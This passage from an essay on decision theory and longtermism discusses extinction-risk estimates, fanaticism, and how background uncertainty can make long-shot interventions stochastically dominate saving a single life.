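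Her case becomes more Pascalian when it relies on the distant future. If 10 billion people live in each century for a billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ future lives, and even the pessimistic estimate implies about four lives saved per dollar. But humanity may not last that long. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses David Thorstad's argument that continuing risk is a serious problem for longtermism, but concludes that the argument fails. It notes that the Stern Review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would survive another 1,000 years on average, with only about 100 billion more lives.

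Longtermists reply that the danger may fall sharply once humanity becomes wiser or settles other planets. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that humanity will then last a billion years, the expected number of future lives is still about 10¹⁴. The calculation is fair, but, as critics complain, nearly all the expected value comes from a doubtful hypothesis. Each further objection only reduces that hypothesis's probability by a factor that a larger imagined future could outweigh.

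The objection about unreliable forecasts is harder to assess. If nobody can forecast extinction, nobody can show that the risk is negligible, and a government that does nothing is relying on a low estimate of it. Unreliable forecasts do more to weaken the case for particular projects, because a donor may not know whether her project helps or harms. That is why ambiguity aversion counts so heavily against Rethink Priorities' risky projects but not against the safer ones.

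### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Even an agent that rejects fanaticism may have to make the same choice as an expected-value maximizer about many of these long shots, because of *background uncertainty*. This is uncertainty about good and bad things that the agent cannot affect, such as the welfare of past people and animals. The argument assumes that the value of the world is the sum of everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live.

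Suppose a donor can either save one life or take a probability *p* of securing an enormous good future. Let *B* be the unknown value of everything she can't affect, and suppose her uncertainty about *B* spans about *W* lives. For any level *t*, we can compare how much each option raises the chance that the world's total value exceeds *t*.

- Saving one life makes the difference only if *B* is within one life of *t*. The chance of this is at most about 1/*W*.
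- The long shot makes the difference if it succeeds and *B* was below *t*, because the enormous future then lifts the total above *t*. The chance of this is *p* times the chance that *B* was below *t*.

In the middle of the range, the long shot does better if *p* is more than roughly 1/*W*. At very low levels of *t*, both chances shrink, and the long shot keeps its advantage only if the probability of extremely bad backgrounds falls slowly enough, which rules out a bell curve. If it does fall slowly enough, and the good future is large enough, the long shot stochastically dominates saving the life, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every level. Agents with bounded utility and agents that follow Buchak's rule must then choose the long shot too, because both respect stochastic dominance.

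Uncertainty about past human welfare alone probably amounts to billions of lives, and including animals makes the range much wider. If *W* is a trillion, the threshold for *p* is about one in a trillion. On Todd's estimate, the donor's $3,500 lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 3 billion. If a surviving humanity has a 1% chance of achieving an enormous good future, *p* is about one in 300 billion, which is above the threshold. On the pessimistic estimate, *p* is far below the threshold, and she may save the life instead.

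When a probability is below the threshold, the size of the stakes no longer matters. A mugger whose threat has a probability of 10^(−20) cannot force the agent to pay by naming more victims. The agent also doesn't have to wear protective equipment every day in case it is carrying an unknown disease that could end humanity. An agent that cares only about people alive today may have much less background uncertainty and so a higher threshold.

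Background uncertainty doesn't settle the dispute with Pettigrew either. In the example with better odds, the intervention raises the chance of a miserable future from 10% to 10.3%. If that future would contain 10¹⁷ miserable lives, uncertainty about a trillion lives elsewhere is tiny compared with the difference between misery and extinction. The intervention still increases the chance of the worst totals, so it doesn't stochastically dominate doing nothing, and a sufficiently risk-averse agent can reject it.
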